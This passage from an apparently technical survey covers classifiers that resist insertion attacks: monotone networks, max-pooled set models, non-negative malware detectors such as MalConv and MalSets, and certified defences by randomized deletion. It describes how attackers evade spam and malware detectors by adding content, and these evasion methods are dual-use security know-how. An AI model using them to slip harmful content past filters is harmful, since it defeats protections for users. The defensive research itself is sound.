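Van der Poel and colleagues connect the harder tests with sensitivity, a measure of how readily a function's output changes with small changes to its input. The most sensitive pattern is an even number of *b*'s, where changing any letter to or from *b* reverses the correct answer. In Li and Cotterell's 2025 experiments, no transformer did better than 52.1% on it. Detecting a phrase is much less sensitive to insertion. If a 200-token text contains the phrase "free prize" once, a word inserted at only one of the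 201 possible places will break the phrase. Random insertions will almost always miss that place, but an attacker who knows the phrase will insert a word there.

Across all four types of network, languages defined by adjacent tokens were slightly easier to learn than those defined by subsequences (85.1% versus 83.6%). Li and Cotterell's global transformers showed the opposite pattern. The two results may be compatible, because three of the four types in the benchmark read tokens one at a time, which makes the preceding token easy to remember. The benchmark's difference between the two kinds of language was also too small to be statistically significant for any single type of network.

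### Inability to represent and failure to learn

A low score can mean that no suitable weights exist, in which case the designer needs another architecture. It can also mean that training didn't find them, and then changing the training may be enough. Li and Cotterell's 2025 experiments help separate these explanations because they also included an LSTM, another network that reads one token at a time, trained on the same patterns. All the transformers in this comparison used global attention and no positional encodings.

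| Pattern | Can the transformer represent it at every length? | Transformer: average | Transformer: best run | LSTM: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with *b* | Yes | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Contains *a* somewhere before *b* | Yes | 98.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Contains *a* | Yes | 88.8% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Contains the phrase *ab* | No | 57.9% | 62.1% | 100.0% |
| Ends with *b* | No | 57.3% | 64.8% | 100.0% |
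| Even number of *b*'s | No | 50.6% | 52.1% | 100.0% |

"Contains *a*" is the simplest pattern in the table, but the transformers averaged only 88.8% on it. Their best run was perfect, so suitable weights exist and training sometimes fails to find them. A designer who gets a poor result on such a pattern can try another random seed or learning rate. On the phrase, all 15 runs failed, but the LSTM scored perfectly, so the training strings contained enough information. In the 2026 experiments, adding one-token local heads solved the problem without changing the training method, which is strong evidence that the attention pattern caused the failures.

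The representation theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. It rules out weights that work at every length, but the tests stopped at 500 tokens. A rough calculation, which isn't in either paper, suggests that five layers could be enough up to that length. The first layer can mark the first token, because that token has no earlier ones to attend to. In the second layer, position *n* can average this mark over the *n* − 1 earlier positions, which gives 1/(*n* − 1) and so identifies the position. A head in the third layer can put nearly all its weight on the preceding token by giving later positions higher scores. The fourth layer can check whether any *b* has an *a* before it.

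Near position 500, the averages at neighbouring positions differ by only about four millionths. The network's 32-bit numbers can represent that difference, but the third layer would have to multiply it by about a million to get a sharp preference. Training apparently didn't find weights that do this. On this view, the failures below 500 tokens are failures to learn, and the theorem explains why even a network that learned such weights must eventually fail, when neighbouring averages become too close to distinguish.

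Li and Cotterell also examined the internal vectors of models they had trained to predict which tokens could come next in a string. For each string, they tried to recover the state of the pattern's smallest automaton from these vectors. The states were clearly separated for two patterns that the architecture can represent, but overlapped for one that it can't. Even a more flexible method couldn't recover all the states for that last pattern. The best run on it still predicted 98.3% of tokens correctly, so a model can perform well without tracking the information that the exact rule needs.

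The choice of mask also affected training. On the pattern "begins with *bb*", the best run with a strict mask reached 100% and the average was 96.3%. When positions could attend to themselves, the best run reached 95.8% and the average was 74.4%.

### What monotone networks can approximate

If a network has non-negative weights and its activation functions (the operations that units apply to their weighted sums) never decrease, then the network is monotone, meaning its output never falls when an input rises. But these restrictions may also prevent it from approximating some monotone functions, in which case it would lose some robust rules as well as the fragile ones.

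A network with non-negative weights and ReLU, the most common activation, can't represent some rules that are robust to insertion. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) explain in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* that such a network can compute only convex functions, whose value halfway between two points is never above the average of their values at those points. Suppose the inputs are counts of the words "free" and "prize". A message with one of each lies halfway between a message with two "free"s and a message with two "prize"s. If the network leaves both of those unflagged, it can't flag the message with one of each. It therefore can't represent the rule "flag messages that contain both words", even though inserting words can't evade that rule.

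Threshold units, which output 1 when their input is high enough and 0 otherwise, remove this limitation. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of them with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of *d* inputs between 0 and 1 as closely as desired. Such a network can also use *dn* + 2*n* units to exactly fit any *n* labelled points whose labels never fall as the inputs rise. For 10,000 texts with 1,000 features each, this takes about 10 million units.

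Threshold units are hard to train because their output doesn't respond to small changes in the weights. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that four layers are also enough with other activations, if the layers alternate between functions that level off for low inputs, like ReLU, and functions that level off for high inputs. Combining the two kinds gives an approximate threshold. They prove that ReLU alone is enough if all the weights are non-positive instead of non-negative.

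These theorems are about what some network can represent, and that network may have to be enormous. Mikulincer and Reichman describe a monotone function that an ordinary threshold network can approximate with a moderate number of units, while any network with non-negative weights needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ordinary training doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the resulting network may not be monotone even if the training data are.

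The vertex cover formula and the result about fitting labelled points together give the lowest training error a monotone network can reach. The designer removes a minimum-weight vertex cover from the training data, and a large enough network can fit everything that remains. The calculation has to use the features the network receives, because they may create violating pairs that the texts didn't have. For example, a network that receives only word counts must misclassify either "free prize" or "prize free" if their correct verdicts differ.

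Universal approximation by monotone networks doesn't extend to targets that aren't monotone. If the correct score is 1 for "free prize" and 0 for "free garden prize", at least one of a monotone network's two scores is off by 0.5 or more, no matter how many units the network has.

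## Building a classifier whose score cannot fall when text is added

A designer who accepts the errors that robustness forces can build a classifier that keeps its flags no matter how much an attacker adds. The method takes three steps:

1. Split the input into parts and compute a vector for each part without using the other parts.
2. For each coordinate, keep the largest value that any part has.
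3. Pass the resulting vector to a monotone head, a final layer whose output can't fall when any of its inputs rises.

### Why the score can't fall

Let φ(s) be the vector of a part *s*, let *S* be the collection of parts, and let *g* be the head. The pooled vector *r* and the score *f* are

r_j(S) = max φ_j(s), over all parts s in S,

f(S) = g(r(S)).

Suppose an attacker adds a collection of parts *o*. The old parts are still there, and the first step gives them the same vectors as before. Each coordinate therefore becomes the larger of its old value and the highest value among the new parts:

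r_j(S ∪ o) = max(r_j(S), r_j(o)) ≥ r_j(S).

No coordinate has fallen, so the head's output can't fall either, and f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S).

The proof holds however much text the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows every weight. It also doesn't depend on how φ works, so φ can be a large neural network with negative weights. The proof does require that additions leave every old part in place and that the vector of each part not depend on the other parts.

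Using several coordinates also solves a problem with a single maximum, which gave "a free afternoon" the same score as the spam. Suppose "free" has the vector (1, 0), "prize" has (0, 1) and every other word has (0, 0). The head adds the two coordinates and flags the message if the total is 2. "Claim your free prize today" pools to (1, 1), so the classifier flags it, while "a free afternoon" pools to (1, 0) and passes. A message that repeats "free" ten times also pools to (1, 0), because a maximum doesn't count repetitions.

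Even this simple kind of head can express complicated rules. Take the rule "free" and "prize", or "password" and "expired". A message satisfies it exactly when it meets all four of these conditions:

- It contains "free" or "password".
- It contains "free" or "expired".
- It contains "prize" or "password".
- It contains "prize" or "expired".

The designer can use one coordinate per condition and give each word a 1 in the coordinates whose conditions it meets. The four coordinates then add up to 4 only if the message satisfies the rule. Any rule about which words are present can be written this way if adding words never breaks it, although some rules need an enormous number of coordinates.

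A more flexible head may need fewer. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) offers one option, developed to prove that systems such as road traffic stay within safe limits. The network has several branches, each of which takes the maximum of some weighted sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotone network. It outputs the lowest branch value. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour prove that such networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth monotone function as closely as desired.

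### How sums lose evidence

Many malware detectors represent a program as a long vector **x**, with a 1 for each known string that the program contains and a 0 for each one it doesn't. The first layer of a neural network multiplies **x** by a matrix *W*. As Herzog and colleagues point out, this is the same as giving each string *s* its own vector **w**_s (a column of *W*) and adding up the vectors of the strings that are present:

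W**x** = Σ **w**_s, over all known strings s in the program.

Such a network is therefore already a set model, but it takes a sum where the recipe takes a maximum. Herzog and colleagues confirmed this by rewriting trained copies of DeepDrebin, a standard neural detector for Android malware, as sum-pooled set models. The rewritten detectors gave the same results without retraining.

An attacker can hide evidence in a sum in two ways. In cancellation, the negative numbers of harmless strings offset the positive numbers of malicious ones. When Herzog and colleagues attacked DeepDrebin, the share of the time that coordinates indicating malware were active fell from 28% to 13%. In accumulation, many harmless strings each add a little to coordinates that count against a malware verdict, until those coordinates outweigh the rest.

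Taking the maximum prevents cancellation, but it isn't a defence by itself, because with an unrestricted head, increasing some coordinates still lowers the score. The attack on a max-pooled model left the malware coordinates unchanged and raised the activity of the harmless ones from 63% to 71%, and this evaded the detector nearly every time.

The proof also holds for a sum if every part's vector is non-negative and the head is monotone, because adding a part then never lowers a coordinate. It doesn't hold for a mean, because adding parts with low values can lower the mean.

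### Non-negative networks and monotone trees

The designs of 2018 obtained the guarantee by restricting the whole model. In a linear classifier with non-negative weights **w** and features that are 0 or 1, the rule is to flag a text when

**w** · **x** ≥ |b|,

where *b* is a negative constant that sets the threshold. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained such models by resetting every negative weight to zero after each update. Harmless words still affect training because they help to set the threshold, but they end up with zero weight.

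They tested the method on two malware detectors that read raw bytes and on two public collections of email. One of the malware detectors, MalConv, is a convolutional network, and the other three models are linear. The attacker knew all the weights but could only add content.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
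| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Runs of six bytes | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Adding seven words was enough to get any blocked message past the ordinary filter for the 2006 mail, and four were enough for 2007. The non-negative filter stopped the attack completely, but on the 2006 mail it caught only 82.0% of unattacked spam, compared with 99.3% for the ordinary filter, and 8.8% of its flags were wrong, compared with 2.6%. Harmless words are apparently valuable evidence in email, as in the message about the school raffle, and a filter that ignores them loses more than the malware detectors did.

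The non-negative filter still did better than the earlier defence that split emails into segments. Under attack, that defence caught 74.3% of the spam in the same collection, and 22.8% of the emails it flagged were not spam. Herzog and colleagues say its weakness is that words added inside a segment can lower that segment's score.

Incer and colleagues used decision trees instead. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a program's features, and the score is the sum of the outputs of many trees. Whenever the training software adds a question, it bounds the outputs so that having a feature never gives a lower output than lacking it. Incer and colleagues trained and tested on more than a million Windows programs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monotone trees detected 62% of new malware, about 13% less than an ordinary classifier. They call this drop the "cost of security". The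 ordinary classifier could also use feature categories that the monotone one had to leave out, so the drop reflects both the constraint and the loss of those features.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy. On an older set of 129,013 Android apps, the ordinary network and the non-negative one both missed 6.29% of malware. The restriction raised the false alarm rate from 0.21% to 0.75% and cut the attack's success rate from 96.7% to zero. Kouzemtchenko also tried to recover some accuracy by penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them. The best such network missed more malware and raised more false alarms, and 18.9% of attacks on it succeeded. One possible reason is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive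 one.

Microsoft deployed monotone classifiers in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. They detect less malware overall than Microsoft's ordinary classifiers, so the service runs both kinds and combines the results. One monotone model was the only classifier to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. A valid digital signature may not be safe evidence that a program is harmless. Several malware families had valid signatures, in many cases because the attackers had impersonated real businesses, so Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures.

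### Two leaks in non-negative MalConv

In theory, no attack should have succeeded against non-negative MalConv, but 0.6% did. Fleshman and colleagues traced the successes to padding. MalConv reads 2.1 million positions and fills the unused ones with a padding value. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than harmless ones, so the network learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malice. Bytes appended to a file, even random ones, replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding vector at zero during training.

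A later attack by Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) was far more successful. In *MAL2GCN*, they inserted harmless-looking code throughout the source code of a malicious program and compiled 2,000 variants. Non-negative MalConv missed 99.92% of them, and ordinary MalConv missed 92.85%. They argue that non-negative MalConv isn't monotone because its embedding layer looks up a learned vector for each byte. A byte value is a label, not a quantity, so non-negative weights in later layers don't ensure that changing a byte raises the score.

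The embedding layer explains why non-negative weights alone don't guarantee robustness, but it probably isn't the main reason this attack succeeded. MalConv takes a maximum over windows of bytes, so its score could not have fallen if all the old windows had survived. Kargarnovin and colleagues suspect that the inserted code changed the compiled file so much that many of the byte sequences MalConv looks for disappeared. If so, adding code to the source removed parts of the detector's input.

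Their own detector, Mal2GCN, represents a program by its functions, the calls between them, and the strings and system calls in each function. With non-negative weights throughout, it detected all 2,000 variants, and its accuracy on unattacked files fell only from 97.4% to 96.4%. It detected 8.6% of the variants when only the final classifier was restricted, compared with 40.1% when nothing was. The variants all came from one program, so they are a narrow test. The proof also covers only additions inside existing functions. Mal2GCN averages the vectors of all functions, so an attacker could lower that average by adding new harmless functions.

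### Why every robust detector is monotone in some sense

The recipe produces robust detectors by making them monotone. Gimenez and colleagues prove the converse, that every robust detector is monotone on suitable features. A simple version of this result uses a single feature, the detector's own verdict, with 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change can lower this feature from 1 to 0. A classifier that returns the feature unchanged is therefore monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

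The argument also shows that the converse is of little help to a designer. Restricting the search to monotone classifiers excludes no robust detector, but the "suitable features" may already contain the whole solution. The hard part is finding features whose values attackers can only raise and that still separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

Gimenez and colleagues try to learn such features from examples of attacks. Their system, ERDALT, puts a linear layer in front of a monotone network. During training, it penalises the linear layer whenever a known attack lowers one of its outputs. For example, an attacker can replace the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx, which lowers the first function's count and raises the second's. The linear layer can learn to add the two counts, so that the replacement leaves the total unchanged. The guarantee holds only if the training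 examples include every change attackers can make and each change always has the same effect on the features.

### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues' MalSets detector follows the three-step recipe. Each part is one string from an Android app. A general text encoder from OpenAI turns each string into 3,072 numbers, and a small trained network reduces these to 200. MalSets then takes the maximum of each of the 200 coordinates across the app's strings and computes a weighted sum of these maximums. Only the weights in this sum are restricted to be non-negative.

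The data are 224,965 apps from Google's app store, uploaded between 2021 and 2024. Herzog and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus programs flagged it, and about one in ten met this criterion. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on those from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they retrained each detector using the correct labels of 400 apps it had classified with low confidence.

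The attackers had a collection of 33,280 pieces of code from harmless apps and could add up to 100 pieces to each malicious app. There were five strategies:

- **Blind random:** add pieces at random, without knowing which features the detector uses.
- **Informed random:** add random pieces that change at least one feature the detector uses.
- **EvadeDroid:** try random pieces and keep those that lower the score.
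- **AdvDroidZero:** use the detector's scores to guide a search through groups of possible changes.
- **White-box:** use full knowledge of the detector to add whichever piece lowers the score most.

The experiments used each piece's recorded effect on an app's features instead of building and running the modified apps. The table gives the F1 score without an attack. F1 combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware found, and a perfect score is 100. Attack success is the share of detected malware that the white-box attacker hid.

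| Detector | F1 | White-box attack success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, non-negative output layer only | 17.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 0% |
| Set model with sum, unrestricted head | 37.8 | 100% |
| Set model with maximum, unrestricted head | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Set model with sum, monotone head | 36.3 | 0% |
| MalSets (maximum, monotone head) | 38.4 | 0% |

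Restricting only DeepDrebin's output layer to non-negative weights reduced performance by 20 points without stopping the attack, because added strings could still lower the values that reach that layer. Restricting all of its weights stopped the attack but left a poor detector. MalSets avoids this trade-off because its encoder can use negative weights to evaluate each string, and the model then takes the maximum across strings, which adding a string cannot lower.

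The zeros in the last column follow from the proof, so the attacks mainly confirm that the implementation is correct. With a linear head, adding a piece *o* to an app *S* changes the score by

Σ w_j · max(0, r_j(o) − r_j(S)),

which can't be negative if no weight *w*_j is negative. For the unrestricted model, the same formula makes the white-box attack cheap to compute. About two-thirds of the pieces typically left that model's score unchanged, because none of their strings exceeded the app's existing maxima. Even so, blind random additions hid 47% of the malware it detected.

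More elaborate monotone heads didn't help much. Herzog and colleagues tried three, of which the best scored 38.5 and the worst 36.4. This fits the earlier example, in which a weighted sum was enough because the coordinates already contained the "or" conditions.

The monotone head still lowers the F1 score by about a fifth, from 48.1 to 38.4. The best existing detector in the comparison scored 43.6 without an attack, but the white-box attacker could always evade it. Monotone trees, adapted from Incer and colleagues' design, scored only 23.9.

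Retraining on attacked apps narrows the gap. In another experiment, the attacker modified every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the detectors could be retrained on the modified apps with correct labels. Attack success against the unrestricted max-pooled model fell to 24.5%, and its F1 was 36.7, slightly below MalSets' 38.4. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was harmless, which probably reduced the number of attacked apps chosen for labelling. The unrestricted model's F1 then fell to 30.3, while MalSets again scored 38.4. MalSets therefore has a larger advantage when attackers can keep their samples from being labelled.

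### Malware that looks like part of a harmless app

If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, the two are a violating pair, and a monotone detector gets at least one of them wrong. The choice of vocabulary can create these pairs. Most Android detectors use a fixed list of strings selected during training. The usual list of 10,000 covers only 28% of the strings in a typical app, so a malicious app may lose the very strings that set it apart. Herzog and colleagues calculated how much of the malware has features that could all sit in a harmless app:

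| Strings the detector can use | Share of malware affected |
|---|---|
| 10,000 selected strings | 32% |
| 100,000 selected strings | 14% |
| All strings | 3% |

Much of the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy thus came from discarded information. A text classifier could have the same problem if it replaces rare words with a single "unknown" token or reads only the most common words.

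However, using every string didn't give the best accuracy. A max-pooled model with a monotone head scored 40.5, higher than MalSets, and was equally robust. It used a fixed list of 100,000 strings and learned a separate vector for each one instead of using the text encoder. MalSets was more reliable, since its confidence separated correct verdicts from mistakes more clearly. The share of affected malware is therefore only a rough guide to how accurate a monotone detector will be.

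### Choosing the parts of a text

An app's strings have no order, and adding one leaves the others unchanged. In text, the designer has to choose parts that stay intact after the insertions the classifier should resist.

| Parts | Additions that can't lower the score | Additions that can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | Tokens anywhere | Characters inside a token |
| Ordered selections of tokens, with gaps | Tokens anywhere | Characters inside a token |
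| Sentences | Whole sentences | Words inside a sentence |
| Windows of neighbouring tokens | Text at either end | Tokens inside a window |
| Every opening stretch of the text | Text at the end | Text at the beginning or in the middle |

With single words as parts, the classifier detects which words occur but not their order, and it gives "kill" the same vector in "kill the process" and "kill my neighbour". Sentences preserve much more meaning. The designer can run any language model on each sentence separately, take the maxima and apply a monotone head. But the program must still split the original text the same way after an addition. If an attacker adds words without a full stop, the program may join them to the next sentence and change its vector.

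A sliding-window classifier doesn't need sentence boundaries, because it computes a vector for every window of, say, 20 consecutive tokens. Text added at either end creates new windows and leaves the old ones intact, so the score can't fall. But a token inserted in the middle breaks up to 19 windows. A text of 200 tokens has 181 windows of this length, and ten well-placed insertions break them all. The new windows may still look harmful enough for the classifier to flag the text, but the proof no longer guarantees this.

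Some details of a windowed classifier can break the guarantee even for text added at the ends:

- **Separate blocks:** Many programs cut long documents into blocks that don't overlap. Prepending one token then moves every boundary and changes every block. The windows have to start at every position.
- **Padding:** A five-word message doesn't fill a window of 20 tokens. If the program fills the rest with padding, appended words replace the padding, as in MalConv. Using windows of every length from 1 to 20 avoids this.
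- **Position numbers:** The encoder must number positions from the start of each window. If it numbers them from the start of the text, prepending changes the vectors.
- **Length limits:** If the classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, an attacker can prepend 512 harmless ones and push the entire message out of view.

Taking a maximum over many windows also raises the number of false alarms. Suppose each window of a harmless text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a flag. If the windows were independent, a text with 5,000 of them would be flagged 39% of the time. Keeping this below 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 500,000 per window. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the real increase is smaller, but a threshold that suits short messages may still be too low for long documents.

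If attackers can insert tokens anywhere, the designer can use ordered selections with gaps as parts, because insertion preserves every subsequence. A text of 200 tokens has 19,900 ordered pairs, but a program doesn't have to list them. Give each token one number *u* for how well it fits the first place in the pattern and another number *v* for the second place. The score of the best pair is

max over i < j of min(u(x_i), v(x_j)).

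The program reads from left to right and stores the highest *u* so far. At each token, it takes the smaller of the stored value and the token's *v*, and the highest result is the score. If only "free" has *u* = 1, only "prize" has *v* = 1 and all other values are 0, then "free garden prize" scores 1 and "prize free" scores 0. Learned values would also let similar words match. Longer patterns need one more running maximum for each additional position in the pattern.

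By Higman's lemma, a classifier with enough of these patterns can represent any rule under which a flagged text stays flagged wherever more text is inserted. However, it also raises false alarms on long texts, where the parts of a pattern can appear scattered.

### Causal models and contextual encoders

In a language model with a causal mask, appending text doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions. If a classifier computes a harm score at every position and takes the maximum, appended text can't lower the result. Appended text can lower the result if the classifier uses only the score at the last position. The detectors for execution logs in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* also produce scores that can't fall when the log is extended.

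Text added at the start can change every vector after it and so lower the maximum. The designer can prevent this by running the model again from each position, as if the text began there, and taking the maximum over all runs. The runs cover every substring, so text added at either end can't lower the score. For a message of 1,000 tokens, the model must process 500,500 tokens instead of 1,000. Stopping each run after 50 tokens reduces the total to just under 50,000, but the classifier then can't recognise a harmful passage that only makes sense when more than 50 tokens are read together.

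In encoders without a causal mask, such as BERT, adding a word anywhere can change every vector, so the score can fall even if the classifier takes the maximum and applies a monotone head. For example, the vector for "free" may indicate spam in "free prize" but not after "feel" is added in front of it. This sensitivity to context makes these encoders accurate, but the proof works only for encoders without it.

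Non-negative weights don't solve the problem either. Attention computes a weighted average, so even when no number in the calculation is negative, adding tokens with the value 0 can lower the result, just as neutral words lowered the mean score of the spam message.

### Monotone language models

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, use monotone networks inside a transformer, but for a weaker purpose. They restrict only the feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each position separately, and leave attention free to handle negation and other effects of context. If **h** is the vector at one position, their layer computes

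F(**h**) = **h** + A⁺ g(A**h**).

The fixed matrix *A* extracts chosen properties from the vector, *g* is a network with non-negative weights, and *A*⁺ converts the result back. If one vector is at least as high as another on every chosen property before the layer, it still is after it.

This guarantee applies to two vectors at one position, but an insertion attack changes the number of tokens. Through attention, the added tokens can lower the chosen properties that the monotone layer receives. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't claim that the whole model is monotone.

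They tested the design on T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, which they used to summarise text. One attack put a short sequence of disruptive tokens in front of the text, and another replaced up to five tokens. An attack succeeded if it lowered the quality of the summary by more than 10% on a standard measure. The design cut the success rate from about 69% to 19% and lowered quality only slightly on ordinary texts. They did not test whether a harmful text stays flagged when someone adds harmless content to it.

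The improvement may also partly reflect how the attacks search for weaknesses. The token-replacement attack follows the model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to small changes, and Cooper and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to smaller gradients in the monotone layers. Smaller gradients can make successful attacks harder to find without making them rarer. Kouzemtchenko found this with another defence, distillation, which seemed to protect a malware detector against a gradient-based attack. However, 95.3% of malware samples modified to fool an undefended network also fooled the distilled one.

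## Guarantees against a limited number of insertions

If a monotone classifier flags a text, it will still flag it no matter what an attacker adds, but it has to ignore every sign of harmlessness that an attacker could add. If the attacker can add only a few tokens, the designer can instead wrap an ordinary neural network in a procedure that provably keeps flagging a text after that many insertions. Researchers call such a proof for a particular text a certificate, and they call the number of changes it covers the certified radius.

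### Voting on thinned copies

One such procedure is randomized deletion. The program makes many copies of a text and deletes each token of each copy independently with probability *p*. It then runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on each thinned copy. Let *v* be the probability that the base classifier flags a thinned copy. The program flags the text if *v* is at least a threshold τ, usually one half.

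Suppose an attacker inserts *r* tokens. The chance that all of them disappear from a given copy is p^r. When they do, what remains is a thinned copy of the original text, which the base classifier flags with probability *v*. Even if it never flags a copy that still contains an inserted token, the new vote share *v*′ satisfies

v′ ≥ p^r · v.

The flag therefore survives whenever p^r · v ≥ τ, which means

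r ≤ log(v/τ) / log(1/p).

With p = 0.995, v = 0.98 and τ = 0.5, the guarantee covers 134 insertions. The attacker may put them anywhere and may know every weight of the base classifier.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, introduced this method and proved a more general theorem. It counts the edits that turn the attacked text back into the original. With *a* deletions, *b* insertions and *c* substitutions, the bound is

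v′ ≥ p^(a − b) · (v − 1 + p^(b + c)).

Undoing *r* insertions takes *r* deletions, so *a* = *r*, the other two counts are zero, and the bound becomes p^r · v as before. In the same example, the guarantee covers 130 edits if the attacker can mix all three kinds, and 642 if the attacker can only delete. Deletions have less effect because thinning removes nearly all the tokens anyway.

A mail filter has access only to the message that arrives. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the defender must therefore consider every original that could have produced it. If the base classifier flags 2% of a received message's copies, any original that is *r* insertions shorter had a vote share of at most 0.02/p^r. With p = 0.995, this bound stays below one half for up to 642 insertions, so the message can't have been made by adding 642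 or fewer tokens to one the filter would have flagged.

Calculating *v* exactly would mean trying every possible set of deletions, so the program estimates it from a sample. If the base classifier flags all 4,000 copies in a sample, *v* is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. These certificates therefore hold only with a stated probability.

### What thinning removes

The base classifier has to recognise harmful texts from fragments, so designers train it on copies with words randomly deleted. At a deletion rate of 90%, a copy of a 230-word email has about 23 words, and the phrase "free prize" survives in only 1% of copies. At 99.5%, it survives in one copy in 40,000. A base classifier that relied on this phrase would flag too few copies to reach a vote threshold of one half.

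Single words have a similar problem. At a deletion rate of 90%, a text needs at least seven telltale words for half of its copies to contain one. At 99.5%, it needs 139. The method suits harmful texts whose evidence is spread over many tokens, such as a long sales pitch or a large malicious file.

A spammer can exploit this, because the vote makes unflagged verdicts as stable as flagged ones. Suppose the base classifier flags none of the thinned copies of a harmless newsletter, and the spammer adds the six words "claim your free prize here now". At a deletion rate of 90%, 53% of copies contain none of the six words and stay unflagged, so fewer than half are flagged and the newsletter gets through.

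Lowering the threshold helps with both problems. With τ = 0.05, the program could flag the newsletter, and the earlier guarantee rises from 134 insertions to 593. But the program then also flags any harmless text if the base classifier misclassifies 5% of its copies.

### Results on malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv, the malware detector that reads raw bytes. On a public collection of Windows programs, it reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that it classified 91% of the test files correctly and certified each of those verdicts against any 128 single-byte insertions, deletions or substitutions.

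The table gives their results for different deletion rates. The last column shows the largest radius the formula allows, which requires a unanimous vote.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
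| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median radii are close to the maximum, so for a typical file the deletion rate alone determines the radius. A better base classifier could improve accuracy or remain accurate at a higher deletion rate, but it could hardly increase the radius at a given rate. The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. On a second collection, a deletion rate of 99% lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

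A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file's size, and malware authors can append far more than that. Huang and colleagues defend the size of the bound by comparing it with the number of bytes needed for a match in YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for patterns. In a sample of files, 83% of the matches with one set of YARA rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so editing that many bytes would be enough to evade most of the rules. This argument is good for attacks that break up patterns, but not for those that use padding to dilute a classifier's score. Adjusting the threshold in favour of the malicious class raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without changing the accuracy.

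### Certificates for text

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies randomized deletion to the words of a text and extends the proof to more than two classes. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a transformer without a causal mask. Each prediction uses 1,000 copies of the text with words randomly deleted, and certifying it uses 4,000. The certificates cover insertions, deletions and substitutions of words.

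| Task | Average length | Deletion rate | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 words | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 words | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| Spam | 228 words | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news | 270 words | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 words |
| Satirical news | 385 words | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

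Accuracy barely fell for spam detection but fell five points for judging whether a film review is positive. Huang and colleagues suggest that whether a review is positive can depend on a single word such as "not", which thinning usually deletes. Spam apparently contains enough separate signs that a tenth of the words is enough to identify it.

Because the certificate covers substitutions, it also offers some protection against invisible characters. Each word that a spammer breaks up with these characters uses one of the six edits, so the guarantee no longer applies if the spammer breaks up more than six words.

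A long email can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, so that long texts all keep about the same number of words. The simple proof for a single rate no longer works, because an attacker who inserts words also raises the deletion rate for the original words. The new proof allows for this by calculating the lowest vote share that any base classifier could have at the new rate, given its share at the old one.

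On spam, the mean certified radius rose from 5.0 words with a fixed rate to 6.3 with one that depends on length. Tuning the rate separately for several ranges of length raised the radius to 12.4 words, while accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.9%. The paper also reports that certified regions contain up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than before. The gain in radius is much smaller than this figure suggests, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly the vocabulary size times the text's length.

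*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) pads or cuts every text to a fixed length and represents each word as a vector. It treats an insertion as a change in word order combined with changes to some of the vectors. The method shuffles the positions, adds random noise to the vectors and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. The paper reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across three datasets, two kinds of model and five attacks, which included synonym substitution, reordering and deletion as well as insertion.

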